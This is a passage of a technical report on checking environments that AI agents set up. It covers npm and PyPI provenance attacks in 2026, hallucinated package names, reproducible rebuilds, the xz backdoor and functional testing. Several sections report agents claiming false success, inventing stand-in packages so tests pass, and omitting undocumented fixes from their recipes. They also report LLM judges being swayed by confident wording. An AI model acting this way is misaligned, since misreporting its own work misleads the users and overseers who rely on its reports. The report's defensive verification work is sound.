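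### Malicious releases with valid provenance

The method above has a serious weakness, which several attacks on npm packages exposed in 2026. In each, the malicious release had valid provenance.

The clearest case is TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published on 11 May, the day of the attack, describes how an outsider proposed a change to the project's code, which one of the project's workflows ran automatically. The proposed code planted malware in a cache of downloaded packages that later builds would reuse. About eight hours later, the real release workflow loaded the cache, and the malware read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Within minutes, npm had accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack's own trusted-publisher identity.

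The maintainers' account establishes that route. SLSA (2026) examined the attestations and found them cryptographically valid, with the correct builder, repository and workflow. A verifier following the five steps above would have accepted all of these packages. The provenance correctly identified where the build ran, but the attacker's code was also running there.

Some reports said the packages had SLSA Build L3 provenance, which would have been a much worse failure for the standard. According to SLSA, however, npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and the isolation required at L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. That is a fair response, but ordinary npm users can't raise the level of someone else's build.

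A verifier could also have caught the attack by following the provenance to the workflow run and checking whether it succeeded, which standard tools don't do. Both runs failed because the malware broke the project's tests, yet new versions still appeared on npm. But TanStack's maintainers regard the broken tests as luck, and a more careful attacker would have left them passing, so this check isn't reliable. Waiting a week before installing new versions would have worked better, since an outside researcher posted a full analysis within about half an hour.

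In the attack on Red Hat's packages on 1 June, by contrast, the provenance contained a visible warning. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorised commits, and that Red Hat removed the bad versions from npm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how those commits became releases. Red Hat's main branch (line of development) required review, so the attacker created temporary branches, some lasting about a second, and put a fake release workflow on each. npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, so it accepted the packages.

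The provenance for one of them, version 3.6.1 of a package called types, lists the branch as `oidc-61fff775`. A user who expected releases to come from `main` or a version tag would have rejected it, but one who checked only the repository would not. BoostSecurity published early and inferred some details, including how Red Hat had configured npm, but anyone can look up the branch in Sigstore's public log. PyPI's trusted publishing has no branch setting either. On both registries, a developer can restrict the branch through GitHub environments, an optional feature.

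In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had linked another attack campaign to a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

### When a repository's name changes hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker do something similar without stealing any credentials. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) gives Bloom's account and GitHub's response.

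Suppose a developer sets up trusted publishing for a package from `oldname/parser` and later renames the account, which frees the name `oldname`. Because npm had stored the repository's name and not the permanent number GitHub gives each repository, anyone who registered the old name and created a workflow with the right filename could publish the package. Bloom successfully carried out the whole attack on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million downloads in total. Bloom researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

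npm started checking the permanent number after the first successful release from a repository, according to Myers's explanation in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), so the flaw only left configurations that nobody had yet used to publish open to takeover. GitHub's fix, announced on 2 October, makes an unused configuration expire after 48 hours.

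A release published this way would have had valid provenance from a repository called `oldname/parser`, and it would have passed if the user had recorded that name as the expected source. The expected source should therefore also include the permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, which Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds contain. GitHub (2026) now adds both numbers to the identity in its own tokens for repositories created after 18 June 2026, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise obtain a token with the old identity.

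| Case | Would checking the repository's name have caught it? | What else could have |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | No | The failed workflow run; a waiting period; an isolated build platform |
| Red Hat, June | No | Checking the branch; a waiting period |
| Recycled repository name, October | No, if the user had written down the old name | Checking the permanent numbers |

### Invented package names

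All of these cases concern a package that the user wanted, but an agent can also install the wrong one. Language models sometimes produce plausible names for packages that don't exist, as Spracklen and colleagues showed in work that Shan cites, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package.

Suppose the agent setting up the invoice program misremembers the package name invoicetext and runs `pip install invoice-text-reader`. An attacker has registered that name, keeps the code in a public repository, and publishes it through a well-isolated build service. The package's provenance is valid, and every field in it is true. If the verifier takes the expected repository from the package's own page on PyPI, all five steps succeed and show who published invoice-text-reader, even though the user wanted invoicetext.

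By its own account, SLSA doesn't directly address lookalike names, though a link to the source can support other defences. The most effective defence is the list of packages the user approved before the setup, since an invented name won't be on it. If the agent asks to add a package, someone should find the name in the documentation of the project that needs it. It also helps to check the package's age, because a package first published last week is unlikely to be a long-standing dependency.

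People are unlikely to do this by hand for every installation. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products, so it benefits from a high estimate, but even a tenth as many would be tedious to check. A harness can at least stop at any name that isn't on the list, so the user only has to check new ones.

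### Why provenance is still worth checking

After the attacks of 2026, some security researchers doubted that trusted publishing had achieved much. BoostSecurity quotes one of them, Adnan Khan, as saying that it has only led attackers to steal GitHub credentials instead of npm tokens. The Red Hat attack fits that description well.

According to SLSA, an attacker still can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. If users insist on provenance from the right repository, an attacker can't get malware past them by registering a similar name, uploading a file to a mirror or stealing an npm token. The attacker has to get into the project's repository or its build, as happened at TanStack and Red Hat. This is harder, and it gives the project more chances to notice. But it only helps if users compare the repository in the provenance with the one they expect, and no assistant did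 so in Shan's trials.

Provenance also helps after an attack, and there is good evidence of this from 2026. npm has deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, and the attacker deleted the branches, but Sigstore's log still holds the branch and commit for each build. Investigators used those entries to connect the packages to activity on the compromised account. A company that saves the attestations for everything it installs can search them for a repository named in a new security warning and find the affected machines without asking each agent what it installed.

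## Rebuilding the environment and comparing the results

The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance because a poisoned cache had brought the attacker's code into the project's real build. Anyone who rebuilt the same commit without that cache would have got different files. An independent rebuild can therefore catch a compromised build that signature and provenance checks miss.

A verifier can rebuild a single package from source to test whether its published bytes came from that source. They can also rebuild the whole environment from the agent's recipe, the script or Dockerfile that is supposed to repeat the setup, to test whether the recipe accounts for everything on the finished machine. Someone else may have already rebuilt a popular package, in which case the verifier can look up the result, but they will have to rebuild the agent's environment themselves.

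### Why the same source gives different bytes

Two builds of the same source often differ even though nobody has tampered with either.

| Cause | What happens | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a program, a manual page or an archive | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that many build tools use in place of the clock |
| File order | Two disks list the same folder in different orders, and the build packs the files in the order it finds them | Sort the list first |
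| Paths | The compiler records the folder it ran in, such as `/home/anna/build` | Always build in the same folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Parallelism | Jobs that run at the same time finish in a different order | Sort the results afterwards, or run one job at a time |
| Unpinned inputs | The build downloads whichever compiler or library is newest that day | Fix every version and digest |

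In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about Debian's rebuilds, Levsen (2026) jokingly lists timestamps six times among the common causes of unreproducible builds before build paths. The list fairly reflects how common timestamp problems were in the early years. Among packages for the Nix package manager, however, embedded build dates explained only about 15% of reproducibility failures, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025).

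The July report from the Reproducible Builds project, Reproducible Builds (2026), describes two tools that help developers find out why builds differ. diffoscope compares two files in depth and shows where they differ. disorderfs is a file system that deliberately varies the order in which it lists files, so a build that depends on file order fails during testing rather than years later.

### How independent rebuilders work

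To reproduce a published package, a rebuilder has to know what the original builder used. Debian, the Linux distribution that supplies most of Ubuntu's packages, records this in a .buildinfo file, which includes the versions of the packages on the build machine. The program rebuilderd uses the file to recreate that machine, builds the package again and compares the result with the copy Debian distributes. Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian and asks for more, since a user who relies on a single rebuilder is only trusting that rebuilder instead of Debian.

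Nix is a functional package manager, meaning it treats a package as the output of a function whose inputs are the package's source, tools and dependencies. A build recipe, called a derivation, specifies these inputs, and Nix runs the build in a sandbox. *Nix* (2026) cites a test on more than seven million packages in which Nix recreated 99.99% of build environments.

The hash in a Nix package's folder name can mislead a verifier, because Nix normally computes it from the derivation and not from the finished files. Two machines can therefore have package folders with the same name but different contents. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system for finding such differences. After each build, a participant's computer signs a statement containing the digests of the derivation and its output, and sends it to a shared server. The server had more than 150,000 reports when the paper was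 written, and anyone can look for builders who got different results from the same derivation.

Packages on PyPI and npm rarely come with a full description of the build machine. OSS Rebuild, which Google announced in July 2025, infers one from the package's published files. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, says it offers provenance for "thousands of packages" from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry crates.io, though it covers only the most popular packages in each, according to the project's page, OSS Rebuild. Before comparing two packages, the tool removes harmless differences such as archive compression, according to Google's description as quoted by Willison (2025).

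If an independent rebuild matches the published package, an attacker could have tampered with it only by compromising both builds in the same way or something they share, such as the source. A mismatch usually has an ordinary cause listed in the table above, but someone has to investigate to confirm that. If the rebuild doesn't finish, the user learns nothing about the published package.

### How many packages match

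| Collection | What the rebuilders tried | Byte-for-byte matches |
|---|---|---|
| Debian "forky", packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, May 2026 | Reproduce the files Debian distributes | 97.2%, with 512 source packages failing |
| Debian "forky", packages for any processor, May 2026 | The same | 98.3%, with 419 source packages failing |
| Debian "forky", stress test | Build under deliberately varied conditions | 36,485 of 38,239 source packages (95.4%) |
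| Nix, packages from 2017 to 2023 | Repeat past builds, over 709,000 in all | 69% to 91%, depending on the year |
| F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps | Repeat 18,904 builds that had once matched | About 78% |
| Popular Python releases, using the OSS Rebuild tool | Rebuild 10,449 releases | 1,131 (10.8%) |

Forky is the next release of Debian. The 97.2% implies a total of roughly 18,000 source packages. In a follow-up to the release team's announcement, Gevers (2026) explains why Debian publishes two kinds of test. Developers use the stress test, whose running count comes from Reproducible Builds, to find weaknesses. The second test checks what users want to know, which is whether the distributed files can be reproduced. Security updates for the current release do worse on the second test, at 82.7%, though only 15 source packages account for the failures.

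Debian's figures should improve because, since 9 May 2026, it has kept packages out of its testing branch if they are new and nobody can reproduce them, or if they used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers (2026) announced the rule in *bits from the release team*, and the team allows exceptions on request. Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, expects that getting all 42,000 source packages reproducible on eight types of processor will take a few more years. On a Debian machine, the command `debian-repro-status` shows how many of the installed packages have failed, which was 60 of 2,268 in Levsen's example. Debian's results can't confirm the packages on the invoice machine, because Ubuntu compiles its own.

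The Python figure is much lower. Dietrich and White (2026) ran the OSS Rebuild tool themselves for *No Snake Oil*, so the figure describes their experiment, not the coverage of Google's service. They started with 12,180 popular releases and removed the 1,731 that contained compiled code, which the tool doesn't build. The tool produced a package for 5,908 of the remaining 10,449, and 1,131 of those packages (19.1%) matched the published file exactly.

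Most of the mismatches came from metadata. A wheel contains a line naming the tool that built it, for example "setuptools (75.6.0)", so a newer version of setuptools changes that file and its digest, which changes RECORD as well. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that uses fixed rules to ignore such differences and records which rules it used. It also ignores comments and formatting in Python code, but not changes to the code itself. Of the 5,541 rebuilds whose source matched the published package, daleq4py classified 78.9% as equivalent.

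If the invoice program's 41 packages were like this sample, and none contained compiled code, about 23 would rebuild, four would match exactly and 17 would count as equivalent. Rebuilding takes little machine time. Dietrich and White put all 10,449 releases through two rebuild tools in about 24 days on one computer, or a little over three minutes per release. The most demanding part is having a person work out why the other packages failed.

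A rebuild can also succeed on the wrong source. Oracle's macaron, the other tool in the experiment, tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun using the commit recorded in the package's provenance. That commit had triggered the release workflow, but a later one updated the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 without any error. Macaron's developers have since fixed this. Using version tags to find the commit can also fail. A study of 2,984 Python packages summarised by Reproducible Builds found that tags seemed to work for 85%.

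For most users, it makes sense to look up each package and treat a match as added assurance but not a requirement, because requiring one would leave them very little Python software to use.

### Rebuilding from the agent's recipe

At the scale of the whole environment, the reference is the agent's finished machine, and the question is whether the recipe leads to the same place. The procedure is roughly this:

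1. Export the recipe. It should contain every command and file needed to get from the starting image to the finished setup.
2. Pin every input: the base image by digest, the Python packages by lockfile, Git repositories by commit, other downloads by digest, and Ubuntu packages by exact version, with saved copies.
3. Run the recipe on a clean machine with no agent, no cached files from the earlier setup and no access to the agent's folders.
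4. Run it again on another clean machine.
5. Compare the two rebuilds with each other, and then with the snapshot of the agent's machine.

The agent can write the recipe itself. Its honesty doesn't matter at this stage, because anything it leaves out will be missing from the rebuilt machine. Some setup systems assemble the recipe automatically. Repo2Run, one of the systems that Matter tested, saves the container's state before any command that might change it and restores that state if the command fails. It then turns the commands it kept into a Dockerfile and builds it. Most harnesses don't undo failed commands, so a failed installation can leave behind files that later steps depend on.

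Step 3 should run without the agent, because an agent that sees a build fail will repair it. The repair may be good, but the recipe no longer describes how the environment was built. If the build fails, the error should go back to the agent with a request to change the recipe, and the next attempt should start on a new machine.

The second rebuild takes only machine time and makes the comparison much easier to interpret. Any file that differs between the two rebuilds varies without the agent's involvement, so a difference in the same file on the agent's machine probably means little. A file that is identical in both rebuilds but different on the agent's machine needs an explanation. This method would miss an agent's edit to a file that always varies. Such files are mostly logs and caches, so the verifier can read any that contain settings or code.

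The best reason to rebuild the environment is probably that, once the new one works, the user can put it into service and delete the agent's machine. Leftover files, abandoned experiments and unexplained edits disappear with the old machine, so the verifier only has to explain the differences that affect the program.

Functional package managers such as Nix make step 2 easier because a Nix recipe specifies its inputs precisely from the start. Nix can also produce ordinary container images. But the agent has to write the whole setup in Nix's language, which is more work than writing a Dockerfile, and any package missing from Nix's collection of more than 80,000 needs its own recipe.

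### Why container images rarely match

A single timestamp in a log file is enough to change a container image's digest. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile. Two of the five layers differed in size from the official ones, by nine bytes and two bytes. The 60-megabyte layer containing Go itself was identical. A program compiled in either image would almost certainly behave the same, but someone who compared only the image digests would have concluded that the rebuild failed.

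Solarin then took 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles and built one Dockerfile from each twice in a row:

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Would not build | 877 |
| Built, and both images were identical | 30 |
| Identical after fixing the timestamps | 209 |
| Still different | 884 |

Only 239 of the 1,123 projects that built (21%) could pass a test that compares image digests, even with adjusted timestamps and almost no time between the builds. In the remaining cases, the contents of files differed too. Among 954 detailed comparisons, 43% showed differences in system logs, 37% in caches or small databases, and 20% in compiled files. Deleting logs and caches at the end of each installation step would remove many of these differences.

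Over longer periods, the larger problem is that the software itself changes. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still built. They could compare the installed packages in 1,096 pairs of old and new images:

| What had to match for every package in the image | Pairs that passed, of 1,096 |
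|---|---|
| The exact version | 70 (6%) |
| The version up to the second number, such as 2.1 | 271 (25%) |
| The version up to the first number, such as 2 | 406 (37%) |
| Only the name | 573 (52%) |

In nearly half the pairs, one image had a package that the other lacked, so a Dockerfile that worked two years ago is weak evidence of what a build today will contain.

The usual advice is to pin versions, but Malka and colleagues found that following published advice on Dockerfiles explained little of the variation between images. Pinning can still be useful, because their checks looked at whether each line of the Dockerfile named a version, and a line can do so while leaving most of the software free to change. For example, Solarin's reproducible Dockerfile pins the web framework Flask to 3.0.0, but Flask installs several other packages whose versions the file doesn't fix. A rebuild a year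 later may therefore differ from the original, even though one on the same afternoon will match. A complete lockfile with digests solves this problem for Python packages.

### Comparing packages and files instead

Since the image digests will rarely match, the verifier compares what the images contain. If the recipe pins everything, the package names and versions should match exactly. The contents, owners and permissions of the files also have to match, but file timestamps can differ.

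The verifier should decide which files to leave out of the comparison before seeing its results. Deleting these files from both copies, where possible, is safer than ignoring them.

Malka and colleagues call two environments functionally equivalent if they have the same components at the same versions. That definition is reasonable for a large survey, but two environments can meet it even if the software in them doesn't work.

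### An undocumented fix

Suppose the agent that set up the invoice program delivers a script of 23 commands. The verifier runs it on two clean copies of the same Ubuntu image and compares the results with the snapshot. (The details are invented, but the problem is a common one.)

| Item | Agent's machine | First rebuild | Second rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | 41 | The same 41 | The same 41 |
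| Ubuntu packages | 612 | The same 612 | The same 612 |
| PostgreSQL settings | As expected | Identical | Identical |
| `/var/log/dpkg.log` | Digest 7a10 | Digest c2e9 | Digest 48bb |
| `/etc/machine-id` | Digest 19f3 | Digest d05c | Digest 6e71 |
| `/usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libtiff.so.5` | Link to `libtiff.so.6` | Missing | Missing |

The log and the machine's identifier differ on all three machines, as they should, but the libtiff difference in the last row is a problem. libtiff is a library for reading TIFF images, a common format for scans. One of the 41 packages contains compiled code that expects version 5 of the library, and this Ubuntu release has version 6. The harness's log shows that the agent saw the error "cannot open shared object file" and created a link that presents version 6 under the name of version 5. The agent left this link out of the script it wrote an hour later.

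Both rebuilt machines have every package, and on both the invoice program starts without errors and reads PDF invoices. It would stop at the first TIFF scan, because nothing loads the library until then, so a quick trial of the rebuilt machine might have missed the problem. The search for files that no package owns would have found the link on the agent's machine, but it would not have shown that the link was missing from the recipe.

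It would be better to find a release of the package built for version 6, put it in the lockfile and run the whole procedure again than to add the missing command to the script. Adding the command would make the next rebuild match, but the package might still fail on some images or misread them. A library normally gets a new number of this kind because programs built for the old version may not work with the new one.

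### A wrong recipe gives the same wrong result

If the agent had included the link, both rebuilds would have matched its machine and the comparison would have found no difference. The comparison would also miss the stand-ins for missing packages in Matter's experiments if the recipe included the commands for writing them, because every clean machine would then have them too. Repo2Run's rebuild has this weakness, and its final readiness check, covered in the next section, doesn't make up for it.

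Rebuilding makes the mistake easier to see. Someone can read 23 commands in a few minutes, and a line that creates a Python package out of nothing looks odd, whereas the same package is harder to find among a few hundred thousand files. This only works if the recipe is short and someone reads it. If a line copies in a large archive the agent prepared earlier, the environment will rebuild perfectly, but the recipe won't show what is in the archive or how it was made.

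### Backdoored source and the xz attack

Rebuilding also can't help if the malicious code is in the source. The best-known case is xz, a compression program that Linux distributions use to unpack other software. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, found a backdoor in it. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had prepared the attack over three years (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). On affected machines with the remote-login program ssh, the attacker could run commands from anywhere.

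Jia Tan published the malicious versions of xz as release tarballs, the source code archives that distributions download. Anyone who rebuilt xz from one of those tarballs under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor byte for byte, and the matching builds would have given false reassurance.

But the tarball differed from the source in Git. The malicious program was hidden in test files that were in both, while the build instructions that extracted it were only in the tarball. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) argues that poor checking of such differences helped the attack succeed. Tarballs normally contain many generated files that Git doesn't, and auditing them is tedious.

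A different kind of rebuild could have exposed this. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (Malka, 2025) proposes rebuilding the program from an independently obtained tarball, such as one generated directly from Git, and checking that the two results are identical. If they are, whatever the maintainer added to the original tarball had no effect on that build.

The xz instructions added the backdoor only when they detected a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package build. The same comparison on another system could have produced two clean, identical programs, so rebuilders should use the same conditions as the distribution's real builds. The method also fails if the attacker puts everything in Git. Somebody then has to find the malicious code by reading it or, as Freund did, by noticing strange behavior.

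### Compilers that survive a rebuild

A compiler can produce a malicious program from clean source code. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognises two programs. When it compiles the login program, it makes that program accept a secret password. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds the code for both changes to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source. Users who read the source will find nothing, and if they rebuild the compiler using their existing copy, they will get another malicious one. If independent rebuilders all use that compiler, their results will match even though they contain the malicious code.

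David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler, T, from an unrelated source to check the suspect compiler, A. Normally, A compiles itself.

1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result A1. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source says.
2. Compile A's source with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, byte for byte.

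If A faithfully implements its source, A and A1 follow the same logic, so they should compile A's source into the same bytes. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, A2 will be clean and won't match A. T can have bugs or even a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't tamper with A in the same way. A's build must be reproducible, since otherwise a harmless timestamp would cause a mismatch.

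Bootstrappable builds avoid the suspect compiler. The developers start with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, got the starting program down to 357 bytes. This greatly reduces what the user has to trust, but the process still runs on an existing kernel and processor.

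Thompson's attack is unlikely in an agent's setup. It is more likely that the agent replaced the `gcc` compiler command with a small script that hides errors or adds options, to compile a library that otherwise fails to build. A rebuild on a clean machine uses the ordinary compiler, so it will expose this change unless the recipe repeats it.

### Drivers, services and data

The recipe doesn't build every part of a working setup. A container uses the host computer's kernel and graphics driver, so identical images can behave differently on different hosts. The verifier has to record the kernel and driver versions separately and test on the kind of machine the user will use.

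Remote services are hard to rebuild, just as they are hard to list in a manifest. If the invoice program sends difficult scans to an online text-recognition service, rebuilding the program won't reproduce last month's answers.

Database files will also differ between two correct machines, because PostgreSQL gives each new database a different internal identifier. The verifier can instead export the table definitions from each machine as text and compare those. Existing invoices, passwords and trained models should come from a backup or another source the user controls, and any that are meant to stay fixed should have their own digests.

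Packages can also disappear after a successful rebuild. In the F-Droid study, 17% of apps that had once been reproducible no longer built at all, and missing dependencies caused 76% of those failures. A user who expects to need the invoice machine in three years should keep the downloaded packages and the finished image as well as the recipe.

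## Testing whether the environment does its job

The invoice machine can fail to read an invoice even if it matches its manifest, passes every provenance check and rebuilds perfectly. Those checks compare the software with a reference, and the reference may describe an environment that doesn't work, so someone also has to run the program on the task the user asked for.

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SETUPX*, had agents set up 22 groups of related projects, such as a server and its client, and three people rated each result. Several of the examples below come from those trials:

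- A component is missing. The AdaLoRA run failed this way.
- Versions conflict. An add-on for the home-automation program Home Assistant needed a release from November 2025 or later, and one agent installed the release from March 2024.
- A driver doesn't match. A container can hold a machine-learning library built for a newer version of CUDA than the host's driver supports.
- A service is unreachable. An agent installed both Python packages of the business program ERPNext, and Python could import them, but the database never started.
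- The agent pursued the wrong goal. MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats, has a server written in PHP. An agent treated the project as a Python one and installed only a client library.

The MISP mistake is particularly hard to find by inspecting files, because a client library can be genuine, complete and working on a machine that was supposed to be a server.

### What the usual signals exercise

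Setup tools and benchmarks use very different signs of success. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

| Signal | What it exercises | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The install command returns exit code 0 | The installer | The command may have installed nothing |
| The container image builds | Every command in the Dockerfile | The program may never have started |
| A static check resolves all imports | Nothing; a tool looks for a package to match each import | A package may crash when Python loads it |
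| Python executes the imports | The packages' loading code, including some compiled parts | Parts that load later, settings and services |
| The test tool collects the tests | The test files and whatever they import | Every test may fail |
| The tests pass | The parts that the developers chose to test | Parts that the tests replace with simulations, such as the database |
| A documented command runs | The program as a user would start it | The output may be wrong |
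| The requested task runs and its output is correct | Everything the task needs, on realistic input | Cases that the test didn't include |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A thorough test suite exercises far more than a documented command that prints a version number.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, use a shorter ranking with three levels. A project is installable if its dependencies install, testable if a test command runs, and runnable if its main program or a test of the whole system runs. Their own setup agent got this far on three collections of projects:

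| Collection | Installable | Testable | Runnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run-Bench, 122 projects | About 120 | 110 | 55 |
| ExecutionAgent-Bench, 50 projects | 45 | 41 | 33 |
| Installamatic-Bench, 40 projects | 36 | 34 | 25 |

Few projects dropped out between installing and testing, but half of the testable projects in Repo2Run-Bench did not reach the top level. Li and colleagues attribute this to incomplete configuration. Some of those projects may also be libraries with no main program to run.

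Even the top level is a fairly low standard. A project reaches a level when a single command at that level returns exit code 0, and nobody checks the output. The agent got the media player mpv to the top level after creating missing scripts and a test video itself, so the result doesn't show whether mpv plays the user's videos.

Combining several signals in one score can hide the problem. *EnvAgent* (2026) measures how often an agent produces a working container image and how good the resulting environments are, then multiplies the two. An agent that succeeds on 60% of projects with perfect quality gets the same score as one that succeeds on 80% with a quality of 75%. The paper also reports the two parts separately, which are more useful to someone choosing an agent.

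### Collecting tests without running them

*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for producing executable projects in large numbers, partly to improve language models' programming skills. Matter found in the released code that the tool decides whether an environment is ready by running `pytest --collect-only`. pytest, a common test tool for Python, normally imports the test files, lists their tests and runs them. With `--collect-only`, it stops after listing the tests.

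Repo2Run's check catches a missing package that a test file imports at the top. But it never runs the body of a test, so it doesn't connect to the database, read an invoice or compare a total. All 58 of the invoice program's tests could fail in an environment that the check accepts.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' trials, two agents set up a Python client for TerminusDB, a database. Both started the database server and installed the client. Qwen Code, a general coding agent, stopped after collecting 1,499 tests. The SetupX agent ran the tests that exchange data with the server, of which 122 passed and five were skipped. Qwen Code's environment might have passed them too, but there was no evidence of that when the agent stopped. The `python` command also failed on its machine because it wasn't on the default search path.

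A quick check is reasonable when building a large collection of projects, since many projects have tests that fail even on a good setup. But a quick check isn't enough for someone who wants to use one particular program.

### Resolving imports without executing them

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) checks Python environments with pyright, a program that reads source code without running it. pyright reports each import for which it can't find an installed package, and an environment passes if pyright reports no such imports. The benchmark has 329 Python projects, and a simple setup script had failed on all of them.

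The best agent's setup scripts returned exit code 0 on 310 of the 329 projects, but only 22 environments passed the pyright check. The agent used GPT-4o, so the low pass rate is out of date, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on exit codes.

pyright's verdict can be wrong in both directions. Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that it misses problems that appear only when the program runs. They also had two experienced developers write setup scripts for 30 of the projects. All 30 scripts finished without error, yet only 20 environments passed. Some of the projects referred to obsolete packages, and others chose their imports while running, which pyright can't follow.

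### What SetupX found

Zhou and colleagues compared signals like these with a more demanding check. They chose 100 projects with tests, some easy and some difficult, from EnvBench's Python collection. Eight systems, all using the language model qwen3.5-plus, tried to set up each project in a fresh Ubuntu container within one hour. The systems were two versions of the team's own SetupX, three general coding agents and three specialised setup tools.

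After each run, two more agents examined the container. The first, called the Prosecutor, looks for faults in a fixed order:

1. Identify the project's language and build tool.
2. Import the main dependencies, using the same copy of Python that the setup agent configured.
3. Run commands from the project's README.
4. Run the test suite.
5. Decide which failures came from the setup and which from the project's own code.

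The Prosecutor then makes specific charges with evidence, and is instructed to make a charge when in doubt. The second agent, the Judge, runs one or two commands to check each charge. It dismisses charges that the evidence contradicts, that concern optional dependencies, or that have an outside cause. If it upholds any charge, the setup fails.

By this standard, SetupX passed on 92 projects, Claude Code on 73 and the specialised tool ExecutionAgent on 59. The specialised tools' own signals, such as a completed image or an exit code of 0, gave pass rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the Judge's verdicts, as mentioned earlier. For EnvBench's agent, 90% of environments passed pyright's static check, but 38% passed when the Prosecutor imported the packages in the container.

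The 52-point difference between the 90% and the 38% is also the largest reported gap between a tool's own signal and the full verdict, so the 38% may reflect some failures unrelated to imports. The 90% is surprisingly high too, since only 20 of the 30 expert setups in Eliseeva and colleagues' test passed. Zhou and colleagues may have selected easier projects or applied the static check less strictly. The finding that static checks pass many broken environments is more trustworthy than the exact size of the gap.

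A larger weakness is that the Prosecutor and Judge are language models, and they run on qwen3.5-plus, the same model as the agents they assess. Zhou and colleagues wrote the instructions for both and also built SetupX, the system that came first. During setup, SetupX uses a separate verifier that looks for many of the same faults, which may give it an advantage in this test. The paper doesn't compare the verdicts on the 100 projects with human verdicts.

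The procedure is also better at removing false charges than at finding missed faults. The Judge considers only the Prosecutor's charges, so a fault the Prosecutor overlooks counts as a pass. Matter reports that SetupX declared success on environments where the tests passed because the agent had invented a package. Still, both agents run commands in the container that a person can repeat, so their verdicts are easier to check than an opinion based on the setup agent's log.

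### Asking a language model to read the log

It takes fewer resources to give the log to a language model and ask whether the agent finished the job. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark determines success by comparing the final database with the correct one, without relying on what the agent says.

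Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

Advani tested five models as judges, with five kinds of instruction. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Even the best judge would put a false success and a real one in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

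Confident language seems to have influenced the judges. They rated conversations containing words such as "successfully" as much more likely to be complete, regardless of what had happened in the database. They were also more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely reported success. A setup report that ends with "all 58 tests passed" and "ready to use" contains similar language.

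A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company could review only 10% of conversations, this program would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But about half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail requests. A company could use it to decide which setups to test first, but not to confirm that a setup works.

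These results apply to judges that only read logs. The judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) has tools for inspecting the environment and instructions to check its current state and confirm that the expected changes exist. It also receives a summary of the earlier agent's work, which could influence it in the way Advani describes. All five judge models that Advani tested are now old. Newer ones may read logs more critically, but a log may not contain the fact they need.

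Advani also found that false success was much rarer where someone other than the agent could check the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, and false successes made up 45% and 48% of failures. (The paper's introduction gives 44% to 52%.) In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, they made up 3%. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, since only one set of tasks allowed it, with 15 false successes, and that set also differed from the others in other ways. Independent checking is still worth having because it finds false reports even if it doesn't prevent them.

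### How to write a functional test

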